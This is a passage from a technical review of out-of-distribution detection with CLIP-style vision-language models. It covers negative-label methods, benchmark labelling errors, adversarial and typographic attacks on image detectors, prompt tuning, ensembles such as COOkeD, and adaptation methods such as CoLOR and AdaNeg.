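One result seems to contradict the importance of pretraining data. In a supplement to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) used more than 20 datasets in turn as the known data and found no clear correlation between CLIP's OOD detection performance and each dataset's distance from YFCC-15M. They describe YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million images, as part of CLIP's pretraining data.

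But the detector was a fine-tuned CLIP, not a zero-shot one. Wang and colleagues had trained it with outlier exposure, which uses extra images as examples of OOD data, and their extra images came from YFCC-15M. The fine-tuning therefore taught CLIP to treat images from its own pretraining data as outliers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this damaged CLIP's original embedding space, which could hide any benefit of being close to the pretraining data.

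The distance measure is also limited because YFCC-15M makes up less than 4% of CLIP's 400 million pairs, so a dataset could be far from it and still close to much of the rest. The known datasets range from handwritten digits to bird species, and they differ greatly in difficulty for reasons unrelated to distance. Those differences could easily obscure a weak relationship between distance and performance.

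In the main part of the paper, Wang and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers by outlier exposure and found that detection improved as the extra training images became more similar to the OOD test images. This supports choosing outliers carefully when training a detector, but it provides little evidence either way about zero-shot CLIP.

### Specialist images and unfamiliar names

For many specialist tasks, nobody can count the relevant pretraining images, so researchers have looked for signs of trouble in the embeddings. Brahma, Roy and Biswas (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning*, measured how far apart frozen CLIP places the classes of a dataset. They calculated the average distance m_T between the embeddings of the class names, and the average distance m_V between the average image embeddings of the classes, then combined them:

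$$\text{diff}=\frac{1}{m_T}+\frac{1}{m_V}-2$$

A high value means the classes are crowded together. For EuroSAT, another set of satellite images, m_T is 0.588 and m_V is 0.627, which gives 1.30. The table shows the six datasets with real class names.

| Dataset | diff | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet (everyday objects) | 0.15 | 99.21 |
| Aircraft models | 0.73 | 80.98 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 1.30 | 47.70 |
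| Quickdraw (simple sketches) | 1.32 | 61.54 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 1.50 | 22.40 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 1.85 | 28.14 |

Accuracy on skin lesions is hardly better than guessing, which would score 20% in the five-class tasks the paper uses as an example. Images are so weakly connected to the right names that MCM has almost no signal for separating listed lesions from unlisted ones.

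Brahma and colleagues report a correlation of −0.713 between diff and accuracy. That figure includes three datasets not in the table, for which they used placeholder class names and set m_T to 0.1 by hand. For the six datasets in the table, the correlation is about −0.94. A high diff indicates that CLIP will have trouble telling the classes apart, whatever the reason, so it isn't a direct measure of distance from the pretraining data, although the paper proposes using it as one. Two bird species that CLIP has seen thousands of times may also have similar embeddings because the birds look alike.

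Zero-shot accuracy can be low even on familiar kinds of images if the class names are uninformative, as in the placeholder datasets. MSCOCO consists of photographs of everyday objects, and its classes were as far apart in CLIP's image space as those of mini-ImageNet, with an m_V of 1.01 for both. Yet zero-shot accuracy on MSCOCO was only 18.61%, because the placeholder names didn't describe the objects. The name of a rare disease or an internal product code could cause the same problem in practice, since CLIP may not associate it with the right images even when the people using it consider it correct.

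Pretraining on the right type of image may not solve this either. In the chest X-ray test by Islam and colleagues, MCM did little better than chance even with versions of CLIP trained on medical data. The differences between conditions can be small compared with what all chest X-rays have in common. A hospital would therefore need to test a detector on the conditions it wants to accept and reject, even if the model's pretraining data included many X-rays.

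## Failures on familiar kinds of image

Zero-shot detectors also make many errors on everyday photographs, even when CLIP recognises the objects well. Some errors come from the list of class names, some from other things in the picture, and some from people deliberately altering the image. Other apparent errors are correct decisions that are counted as wrong because of mistakes in the test sets.

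### Similar classes and long lists of names

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested MCM with CLIP-B/16 on the same near-OOD images while varying the list of known classes. AUROC fell from 84.60% with 200 ImageNet classes to 68.90% with all 1,000. Far-OOD AUROC fell much less, from 96.90% to 91.33%.

A longer list of names gives an unknown image more chances to match one. If "bagel" isn't on the list, a photo of a donut may match no name well. Once "bagel" is added, the donut scores almost as high as a real bagel. A known image gains much less from the extra names because its own name was already on the list.

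A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose an OOD image's cosines with the known names are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.025. The highest of 200 draws is on average 0.069 above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 0.081 above it. Suppose also that a known image's cosine with its own name averages 0.10 above the same mean, and that the difference between this cosine and the OOD image's highest one has a standard deviation of 0.03. Going from 200 names to 1,000 then lowers AUROC from 85% to 74%. In practice the cosines aren't independent, and adding a name that closely resembles the unknown class lowers AUROC far more than adding a random one.

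Mislabeled test images probably explain part of the measured gap. The near-OOD images come from NINCO and from SSB-hard, a set of ImageNet-21K classes chosen to resemble those of ImageNet. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced NINCO, found that 41.6% of a sample from SSB-hard showed one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If those images score like ordinary images of the ImageNet classes, removing them would raise the 68.90% by about 5 points, so most of the 16-point gap would remain.

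The effect also appears when the known and OOD classes are swapped. *NegRefine* reports that NegLabel had an FPR95 of 1.89% with 10 ImageNet classes as known and 99 others as OOD, and 52.89% after the swap.

Near-OOD classes are hard for trained classifiers too. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, scoring images by Mahalanobis distance. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. But its average FPR95 over NINCO's 64 classes was 27.5%, compared with 79.8% for MCM with a base-size CLIP and 67.1% with a larger one.

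Mistakes in ImageNet itself provide a harder test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a striped freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". About 55% of the images show a close relative of the class on the label, such as a different breed or another species of the same genus. The images were collected in the same way as those of the known classes, so a detector can't pick them out by style.

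The table gives FPR95 in per cent for different sets of negative labels. The first row uses the best of seven scores that need only the known class names. The eight models include CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP.

| Names added to the known classes | CLIP-B/16 | Average of eight models | Average on 13 other OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 77.8 | – |
| 5,000 dictionary words (NegLabel) | 80.2 | 74.6 | 47.2 |
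| Categories from a language model (EOE) | 79.7 | 70.2 | – |
| 20 similar classes per known class | 73.4 | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| Dictionary words and similar classes | 71.7 | 58.8 | 46.8 |
| True names of the OOD classes | 33.6 | 13.8 | – |

GPT-5.4 listed the similar classes, 20 for each ImageNet class, or about 19,600 in all. They helped more than any other practical list on these images, but used alone they did worse than dictionary words on the other OOD sets. On iNaturalist plants, FPR95 was 40.4% with the similar classes and 1.2% with the dictionary words. Using both lists is the safest choice when the user doesn't know what kind of OOD image to expect.

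Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models' embeddings are good enough and that the missing names are what limits detection. The evidence only partly supports this, because the true names cover only the 522 classes in the test. A real list would have to cover every class similar to a known one, and each extra name could also match an image of a known class. When they increased the number of similar classes per known class from 20–40 to about 74, FPR95 rose from about 59% to 60.9%.

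### Scenes with several objects

MCM gives higher scores to images that match one name much better than the rest, so it can fail when a picture shows several known objects. A street scene with a person, a dog and a car matches three known names about equally, so it may score lower than a picture of a single unknown object.

*CMOOD* (Liu, Nian and colleagues, 2024) measured this on Pascal VOC and COCO, two sets of photographs that often show several labelled objects. The OOD images came from a filtered version of ImageNet-22K. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

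| Detector | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 73.81 | 63.34 |
| GL-MCM | 72.98 | 48.96 |
| NegLabel | 35.83 | 33.24 |
| CMOOD | 23.87 | 20.37 |

GL-MCM, which also scores parts of the image, hardly helped on Pascal VOC. NegLabel did much better, probably because it adds up the probabilities of all the known names, so the score doesn't drop when the probability is split among several known objects.

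CMOOD replaces the single best match with an average of the k best. It compares the image with the known names B, a set of related concepts P and a set of distant words N:

$$S(x)=\big[\mu_k(B,x)-\mu_k(P,x)\big]+\big[\mu_k(B,x)-\mu_k(N,x)\big]$$

Here μ_k is the average of the k highest cosines between the image and a set of texts. P contains GPT-4's lists of each known class's features, broader categories and commonly associated objects, and N contains words from a dictionary, as in NegLabel. The first bracket is for lookalikes, such as an okapi when "giraffe" is a known class, because the okapi may match a description like "four-legged creature" better than it matches "giraffe". The second bracket detects images unlike any known class. On Pascal VOC, each bracket alone gave an FPR95 of about 36%, and both together gave 24.78%.

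These results may overstate how well CMOOD handles crowded scenes. ImageNet images usually have one main subject, so the known and OOD images differ in composition as well as in class. When the OOD images came from SSB-hard instead, CMOOD's FPR95 on Pascal VOC was 59.62%.

Two descriptions can also compete when there is only one object. One ImageNet photograph shows a leaf-shaped necklace. Its cosine similarity is 0.289 with "necklace" and 0.291 with the negative label "pinnate-leaved item", so the detector CSP wrongly rejects it. Looking at smaller regions can't separate the two descriptions because both apply to the same object. *NegRefine* combines them into "necklace and pinnate-leaved item", which has a cosine similarity of 0.340 with the image, and its second score rewards this increase.

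### Negative labels that fit known images

The necklace and the bee on a flower are hard cases because both descriptions are correct. In other cases, the negative label should never have been on the list. The next table uses the cosines that *NegRefine* reports for four known images that CSP rejected. The last column is the known share at a temperature of 0.01, calculated here from only the two known names and two negative labels with the highest cosines.

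| Known image | Cosine with its class name | Closest negative label | Cosine with that label | Known share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | 0.319 | blue-eyed African daisy | 0.348 | 0.03 |
| Beach | 0.275 | Costa Rica | 0.315 | 0.02 |
| Bee on a flower | 0.302 | tickseed sunflower | 0.319 | 0.14 |
| Leaf-shaped necklace | 0.289 | pinnate-leaved item | 0.291 | 0.32 |

The threshold that accepts 95% of known images was 0.91 for this score, and all four images fall far below it. The daisy and the beach score lowest, although neither picture is unusual. CLIP tends to give a specific description a higher cosine than a general one, so any subcategory of a known class is a risky negative label. Place names cause trouble for a different reason: captions of beach photographs probably often include the location, so CLIP associates "Costa Rica" with beaches in general.

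*NegRefine* uses a language model to filter out both proper nouns and subcategory labels. With the second score already in use, removing only the proper nouns lowered average FPR95 from 31.70% to 31.09%. Removing only the subcategories lowered it to 30.82%, even though there are far fewer of them.

The language model is still needed even though WordNet has its own hierarchy of categories, because WordNet puts "African daisy" beside "daisy" instead of under it and divides the kinds of mushroom between two branches.

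The filters partly counteract the remedy for near-OOD images, because names close enough to catch lookalikes are also more likely to match known images. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed a suggested name only if it was itself a known class, so subcategories could remain on their list. Applying *NegRefine*'s subcategory check to that list would be an obvious experiment.

### Ambiguous names and negation

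Whether an image counts as known can depend on which name the detector is given for a class. ImageNet describes one of its classes with several keywords, including "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", the scientific name of the Bornean species. A detector given "orangutan" should accept a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan, but one given "Pongo pygmaeus" should reject it.

Categories can also overlap without either containing the other. In WordNet, "police dog" is neither above nor below any breed, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are a known class in ImageNet. A benchmark that picks OOD classes by their place in the hierarchy would count those pictures as OOD.

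Bitterwolf and colleagues left every such case out of NINCO. This makes the benchmark fairer, but a good result on it is no evidence that a detector handles ambiguous names well. That requires a separate test with images from both sides of the intended boundary. More specific wording, such as "Bornean orangutan", can remove the ambiguity for people, but CLIP may be unable to distinguish the two species.

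Class descriptions that use negation fail even when their meaning is clear. If an airport wants to accept pictures of an empty runway, it might name the class "a runway without an aircraft". A photograph of an aircraft on a runway may match this text very well, because it contains both objects the text names. Web captions mostly describe what a picture shows, so CLIP's training data has few examples that teach the meaning of "without". CLIPN partly fixes this by adding a text encoder for negated descriptions. A user of ordinary CLIP can avoid the problem by writing "an empty runway" and adding "an aircraft on a runway" as a negative label.

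### Attacks through small pixel changes

An attacker can also alter an OOD image so that the detector accepts it. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked the CLIP detector that receives the names of both the known and the unknown classes. Its score is the image's highest similarity to a known name minus its highest similarity to an unknown one. At each step, the attack calculates how the score changes with each pixel value, then shifts every value slightly to raise the score.

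Tiny changes are enough because there are so many pixels. If gᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to pixel value i, and ε is the size of the change, then for small changes

$$S(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g))\approx S(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1 and the score's slope with respect to them averages 0.00017 in size, changing every value by ε = 1/255 in the direction that raises the score adds about 0.1. This is larger than most of the gaps between names in the examples above.

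Fort used CIFAR-100 as the known data and altered 128 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, or one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The table compares CLIP with detectors based on a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

| Detector | AUROC before (%) | AUROC under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP with both lists of names | 94.68 | Below 10 |
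| Transformer, maximum softmax probability | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 71.84 |

An AUROC below 10% is much worse than guessing. It means that the altered OOD image scored higher than the genuine known image in more than nine out of ten pairs.

Fort found partial remedies, but tested them on the transformers, not CLIP. Averaging the relative Mahalanobis scores of two models kept AUROC at 78.64% under attack. Restricting the attacker to changing the original 32-by-32 images, instead of versions enlarged to 384 by 384, kept it at 93.11% even with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The smaller images have 144 times fewer values to change. This protection disappears if users can submit large images directly.

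Another approach is to change the encoder. *Robust CLIP* (2024) notes that such attacks also work against CLIP when it is used as a zero-shot classifier, and fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images without labels. A more stable embedding should also make the OOD score harder to manipulate, but this needs separate testing because fine-tuning can change how well the embedding separates known from unknown classes.

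The attacks are a particular concern for zero-shot detectors because so many of them use the same public encoder. An attacker can download CLIP, guess the class names and calculate the pixel changes without contacting the target system. Keeping the threshold secret offers little protection if the attack can push the score far above any plausible value. An attack prepared for one detector may also work on others with the same encoder. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to attack models unrelated to it, so replacing CLIP with a private classifier doesn't remove the danger.

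### Text written in the image

Attacks that use written text are much simpler because they need no calculation. CLIP learned from captions, and a caption often repeats the words on a sign or label in the picture. Writing a class name on a note and sticking it to an object can therefore move the image's embedding towards that of the name. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists earlier work in which such typographic attacks caused wrong classifications, bypassed safety filters and triggered harmful output from image generators.

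Researchers have built several test sets for typographic attacks. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) introduced RTA-100, with 1,000 images in 100 categories. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) tested 579 texts as attacks on zero-shot classification. It counts an untargeted attack as successful if CLIP no longer gives the true class, and a targeted attack as successful only if CLIP gives the class written in the image.

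These success rates don't translate directly into an AUROC for an OOD detector. An attack can change the predicted class from one known name to another while the detector still correctly accepts the image. But the same shift in the embedding can affect the score. Suppose the known names are "dog", "cat" and "car", and an OOD photo of a mug has cosines of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19 with them. If a note reading "dog" raises the first to 0.27, the best match's lead over the average grows from 0.007 to 0.053, close to the 0.06 of the real dog photo in the earlier MCM example. (The cosines are again invented.)

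Text can cause the opposite error in a detector with negative labels. A photo of a dog beside a sign reading "ship" may match the negative label "ship" and be rejected. With 10,000 dictionary words as negative labels, ordinary shop signs might cause this error without any attacker. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) provides images that would suit a test of this. It uses an image editor to add text to 5,000 ImageNet photographs in seven forms, including street signs, billboards and watermarks.

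*Dyslexify* finds the parts of CLIP's image encoder that respond to written text and suppresses them at inference, without fine-tuning. This could protect OOD scores as well as classifications, but it would also remove useful information when the text identifies the object, as on a road sign or a medicine bottle.

### Known objects in the OOD test sets

Some apparent failures are correct decisions, because some images in OOD sets show known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues did the manual check of OOD sets that *NegRefine* relied on. They removed an image from the sample if any ImageNet object was visible, even in the background. Rozumnyi and colleagues later compared the full sets with the cleaned samples, using a large classifier trained on ImageNet and choosing the best of 21 scores each time.

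| OOD set | Images that show a known class (%) | FPR95, full set (%) | FPR95, cleaned sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Across all eleven sets compared, cleaning lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, so the figures for individual sets are less certain than the average.

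Some of the errors are in the choice of classes. Places includes hayfields as an OOD class although "hay" is a known class, and the fungi in Species are largely mushrooms, another known class. In other cases the class is valid but the image contains a known object, as in the many photographs of zebras in the "striped" texture class.

An OOD image that also contains a known class can make a better model look worse. One such photograph shows a flying fox with oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as correct.

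A perfect detector would therefore score badly on Places. If it accepted 95% of all images with a known object, it would accept about 57% of the set, giving an FPR95 of 57%. In tests by Cao and colleagues, MCM had an FPR95 of 44.71%, and they got 13.24% with the true names of the OOD classes. Both figures are below 57%, so at least some of that apparent success must come from rejecting images that contain known objects. Whether those rejections are wrong depends on the application, since a user who cares only about the main subject may want to reject a desert road with a pole beside it.

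The benchmark's in-distribution set has errors too. The 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 50,000 validation images rejects 2,500, and with a perfect detector, about a quarter of those 2,500 would in fact be OOD.

Zero-shot CLIP still performs poorly on near-OOD images when the test set has been corrected. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every NINCO image by hand, and MCM still accepted most of them. CLIP did well on their simplest tests, synthetic images such as plain black or grey squares, which several detectors based on Mahalanobis distance accepted as known. Rejecting blank images reliably therefore doesn't show that a detector will reject near-OOD ones, such as a donut when bagel is a known class.

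## What is gained and lost by adding source or target data

A detector that learns from labelled source images or unlabelled target images can do much better than MCM. But its scores depend on those images, so a biased source or a sequence of target images that is unrepresentative by chance can make it worse. This risk depends on how much of the detector the added data can change.

### Tuning the prompt with a few source images

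*How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) compares zero-shot CLIP with four ways of adapting it using 16 labelled images per class. All four leave CLIP's encoders unchanged.

CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with four learned vectors a₁ to a₄. With T for the text encoder, the embedding of class k becomes

$$t_k = T(a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4, \text{name}_k)$$

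Training adjusts the vectors to raise the softmax probability of each source image's label. All classes share the same four vectors, which contain only about 2,000 numbers, so the source data can distort any one class only to a limited degree. CoCoOp also adds a vector that a small network computes from each image.

TipAdaptor keeps the ordinary prompt and stores the embeddings u of the source images. It scores class k by the image's similarity to both the name and the 16 stored examples:

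$$\cos(v,t_k)+\frac{w}{16}\sum_{d=1}^{16}e^{-\beta(1-\cos(v,u_{kd}))}$$

The user chooses the weight w and the sharpness β, and nothing needs training. TipAdaptorF starts from the same stored embeddings and then trains them.

The table shows results for Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about 100 varied kinds of object. FPR95 is averaged over the four usual OOD sets.

| Method | Accuracy on known classes (%) | FPR95 with the MCM score (%) | FPR95 with the highest similarity (%) |
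|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 92.90 | 15.28 | 37.96 |
| CoOp | 95.30 | 6.41 | 8.35 |
| CoCoOp | 95.00 | 5.02 | 5.94 |
| TipAdaptor | 95.01 | 6.19 | 13.86 |
| TipAdaptorF | 95.66 | 6.07 | 14.78 |

Every method more than halved FPR95. Ming and Li found that prompt tuning reduced the angle between known images and their nearest class embedding and increased it for OOD images, by only a few degrees. CoOp can't change the image embeddings, so its whole improvement comes from better-placed class embeddings.

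On Stanford-Cars, zero-shot CLIP already had an FPR95 of 0.11%, so the source images mainly helped tell the car models apart. TipAdaptorF raised accuracy from 65.27% to 83.40%.

On ImageNet, training CoOp on 16,000 labelled photographs gave an average FPR95 of 37.74%, compared with 42.74% for zero-shot MCM. NegLabel reached 25.40% on the same OOD sets by adding dictionary words and no photographs, so extra names lowered FPR95 more than extra images did. CoOp did improve classification accuracy on the known classes, from 68.77% to 71.63%.

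The study measured these gains with source data that matched the target, since the known test images came from the same datasets as the source images. It doesn't measure the effect of a mismatch, such as tuning a prompt on studio photographs and using it on customers' snapshots.

### Linear probes and full fine-tuning

A linear probe learns its class weights from source images and has far more parameters than CoOp, so it can fit the source more closely. With only 16 images per class, this improved detection only slightly. On Caltech-101, Ming and Li's probe had an FPR95 of 14.04% with the maximum softmax probability, close to zero-shot MCM's 15.28%.

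With much more source data, the result depends on how the detector turns the probe's outputs into a score. Ming and colleagues trained a probe on ImageNet using CLIP-L/14. It raised accuracy from 73.28% to 84.12%, but with the maximum softmax probability as the score, FPR95 was 53.71%, much worse than MCM's 38.17%. The same probe did better than MCM, at 29.42%, when they used the energy score:

$$E(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

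Adding 5 to every output z_k raises E by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The energy score therefore reflects the overall level of the outputs, which evidently helped separate known images from OOD ones in this test. So the poor softmax result doesn't show that the probe had lost the information needed for detection.

Full fine-tuning lets the source data change the image encoder, which has about 87 million parameters in a base-size vision transformer. This didn't guarantee better detection on ImageNet. A large vision transformer with all its weights fine-tuned had an FPR95 of 43.65%, against 38.17% for MCM with an encoder of the same size, although the two also differed in their pretraining and detection score.

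Full fine-tuning can also break the alignment between image embeddings and CLIP's text embeddings, because it changes the image encoder. A user who later adds "mountain" to the list of classes then can't assume that the new name will work. A probe avoids this problem because it leaves the original encoder unchanged.

### When the source teaches the wrong cue

In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Ming and colleagues used it to test the detection of OOD images that share these backgrounds but show something other than a bird, such as a boat on water.

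| Detector | What it uses from the source | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP, maximum softmax probability | Images and labels | 39.57 | 90.99 |
| MCM | Nothing | 5.87 | 98.36 |
| Mahalanobis distance on CLIP embeddings | Images and labels | 2.21 | 99.55 |

Ming and colleagues attribute the first row to the misleading correlation, which a model can learn during fine-tuning but which MCM is never exposed to. To illustrate with an invented example, let h be 1 for water and −1 for land, and let b be 1 for a waterbird's body, −1 for a landbird's and 0 for a boat. A classifier trained on the biased source might give the two classes outputs that differ by 2h + b. If the training birds were spread evenly over both habitats, the difference might be 3b instead.

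| Image | Top probability, biased source | Top probability, balanced source |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 73%, as a landbird | 95% |
| Boat on water | 88% | 50% |

With the biased source, the boat outranks a real waterbird on land.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the fine-tuned detector and MCM also use different scores. On ImageNet, changing only the score moved a probe's FPR95 by 24 points. A cleaner test would fine-tune the model once with the correlation and once without it, and use the same score for both.

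The Mahalanobis result also shows that a biased source does not have to ruin a detector. With μ_k for the average embedding of class k and Σ for the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the Mahalanobis score is

$$S(x)=-\min_k\,(v-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k)$$

A two-class classifier keeps only the features that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and drops those the two classes share, such as looking like a bird. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction of the embedding, so a boat can be far from both class averages simply because it isn't a bird.

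The same method is unreliable on other datasets. On ImageNet, its AUROC was nearly 18 points below MCM's. With only ten ImageNet classes as known and 20 similar ones as OOD, its FPR95 was still 78.32%, compared with 5.00% for MCM, so a large number of classes is not the only cause. Ming and Li suggest that CLIP's embeddings may not form the bell-shaped clusters that the distance assumes. The covariance is also hard to estimate from few source images, since a symmetric 512-by-512 matrix has 131,328 separate entries. On Caltech-101 with 16 images per class, FPR95 was 46.34%.

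### Averaging trained and zero-shot classifiers

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues combine the approaches instead of choosing between them. Their ensemble, COOkeD, averages the class probabilities from an ordinary trained classifier, a linear probe on CLIP and zero-shot CLIP:

$$p_{\text{ens},k}=\tfrac13\left(p_{\text{trained},k}+p_{\text{probe},k}+p_{\text{zero-shot},k}\right)$$

The detection score can be the largest averaged probability or the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

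Averaging helps because the three classifiers often make different mistakes. Suppose the known classes are runway, harbour and orchard, and the image shows a quarry (the probabilities are invented).

| Classifier | Runway | Harbour | Orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

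Each classifier is fairly confident, but they disagree on the class, so averaging their probabilities gives a less confident prediction. If all three had given those top probabilities to "runway", the average would have been 0.77. Taking each classifier's top probability before averaging gives 0.77 in both cases, which hides the disagreement. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that this version consistently performed worst.

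On PatternNet's satellite images, the COOkeD ensemble raised near-OOD AUROC from MCM's 71.85% to 92.54% with a ResNet-50 as its trained classifier. Without the probe, it reached 85.25%. Most of the gain came from the source images, since a probe alone did even better on this task. In a comparison that used a ResNet-18, the ensemble scored 94.30%, two points below the probe. On textures it scored 77.70%, three points below the probe. Including zero-shot CLIP is therefore a precaution that can reduce accuracy in domains where CLIP is weak.

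Two of the three classifiers learn from source images, so changing the source data can shift any averaged probability by at most two thirds. The next table shows how much performance drops in the two earlier tests, CIFAR-100 with wrong source labels and ImageNet with covariate-shifted target images.

| Measure (%) | COOkeD before the change | COOkeD after | Zero-shot CLIP after |
|---|---|---|---|
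| Accuracy, wrong labels | 86.16 | 74.60 | 66.50 |
| Near-OOD AUROC, wrong labels | 84.32 | 78.00 | 73.99 |
| Far-OOD AUROC, wrong labels | 93.75 | 92.51 | 82.19 |
| Accuracy, covariate shift | 77.26 | 64.67 | 59.22 |
| Near-OOD AUROC, covariate shift | 82.22 | 68.12 | 66.17 |
| Far-OOD AUROC, covariate shift | 93.01 | 83.79 | 81.90 |

COOkeD outperformed zero-shot CLIP on every measure, even when 40% of the labels were wrong. Covariate shift lowered its near-OOD AUROC by 14 points, compared with 9 for zero-shot CLIP, and reduced its lead from 7 points to 2.

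Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested an ensemble that needs no source data or training, which averages three zero-shot CLIP models of different sizes. With covariate shift on ImageNet, it had an average AUROC of 74.76%, compared with 68.70% for COOkeD with CLIP-B/16. Much of that advantage comes from including the larger CLIP-L/14. COOkeD reached 75.18% when it used that model, so source images added almost nothing under this shift. They helped more on textures, where CLIP was weak. There, COOkeD scored 87.95% even with the smaller model, compared with 79.42% for the zero-shot ensemble.

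### Learning from a batch of unlabelled target images

Unlabelled target images show what the unknown classes look like, without saying which images they are. CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, finds them by comparing the target with the source. Let h(x) be 1 if the detector flags image x as new and 0 otherwise. The learning rule is

$$\min_h\ \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{x\in\text{source}}h(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{x\in\text{target}}h(x)\ \ge\ a$$

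The detector must flag at least a fraction *a* of the target images while flagging as few source images as possible. Every source image belongs to a known class, so flagging one is always a mistake.

Suppose that, of 1,000 source images, 50 show factories and the rest show other workplaces and shops. Of the 1,000 target images, 400 show factories, 70 show mountains and 530 show other known scenes.

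| Images flagged as new | Source images flagged | Target images not flagged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 0 | 930 | 930 |
| Mountains and factories | 50 | 530 | 580 |

A domain discriminator, which is trained to tell source images from target images, minimises the sum in the last column, so it tends to flag the factories. CoLOR with a = 7% flags only the mountains, because flagging them meets the quota without any mistakes on source images.

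Nobody knows the right value of a in advance, so CoLOR tries several:

1. It trains one network with a separate output for each candidate value of a, along with outputs that name the known classes.
2. It checks each output on source and target images held back from training.
3. Among the outputs that flag less than 1% of the source images, it keeps the one that flags the most target images.

In the example, an output that flagged all the factories would flag 5% of the source and fail the check.

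Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified problem with one known class and more model parameters than images, the domain discriminator's AUROC is below 50% and that of a simplified CoLOR is above 90%, with high probability. The proof requires that unknown images are rare and that the background shift is much easier to detect than the unknown class, so the discriminator mainly learns to detect the shift.

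CoLOR's assumptions fail when the target contains a kind of known image that the source lacks, and the method cannot detect this. Suppose that 30% of the known target images were taken at night and the source has no night photographs. Flagging all 279 of them adds no false positives on the source, so step 3 favors doing so. Only 70 of the 349 flagged images would then be mountains. A known scene that makes up less than 1% of the source could also be wrongly flagged, because the detector can flag every example of it and still pass the check.

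If known and unknown images aren't separable, flagging the unknown ones means flagging similar source images too. For example, a new kind of shop might look so much like the known ones that CoLOR fails to flag it, because it must keep the share of source images it flags below 1%.

CoLOR's results vary accordingly. On the indoor scenes of SUN397 with a ResNet-50, it had the best AUROC in 14 of 15 runs. On CIFAR-100, with a network trained from scratch, it was best in only 10 of 25 runs, and its AUPRC was 33%. It correctly classified 83% of the SUN397 images from known classes, compared with 72% for an ordinary classifier trained on source data. That gain doesn't necessarily come from the target data, because CAC reached 85% using only source data.

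In universal domain adaptation, a broader version of the task, the source may also contain classes that the target lacks. If only the source has railway stations, a method that tries to make the two datasets look alike may match the target's mountains to the stations. Starting from CLIP gives some protection, because the name "station" helps indicate what belongs in the class. But the method then depends on pretraining again, and an OOD image might match any of the extra class names that the target doesn't need.

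### Updating a zero-shot detector during use

Test-time adaptation needs no source images and doesn't wait for a complete batch of target data. AdaNeg, which Zhang and Zhang introduced in 2024, adds it to NegLabel. The text embeddings stay fixed, but the detector gradually collects images to go with them:

1. Compute NegLabel's score for a new image.
2. If the score is high, store the image's embedding under a known class. If it is low, store it under a negative label. Zhu and colleagues use AdaNeg's cutoffs, 0.75 and 0.25.
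3. Leave images with scores in between out of the store, because their labels are doubtful.
4. Score images by their similarity to the stored images as well as to the text.

The decisions in step 2 are pseudo-labels: the detector treats its own guesses as if they were correct.

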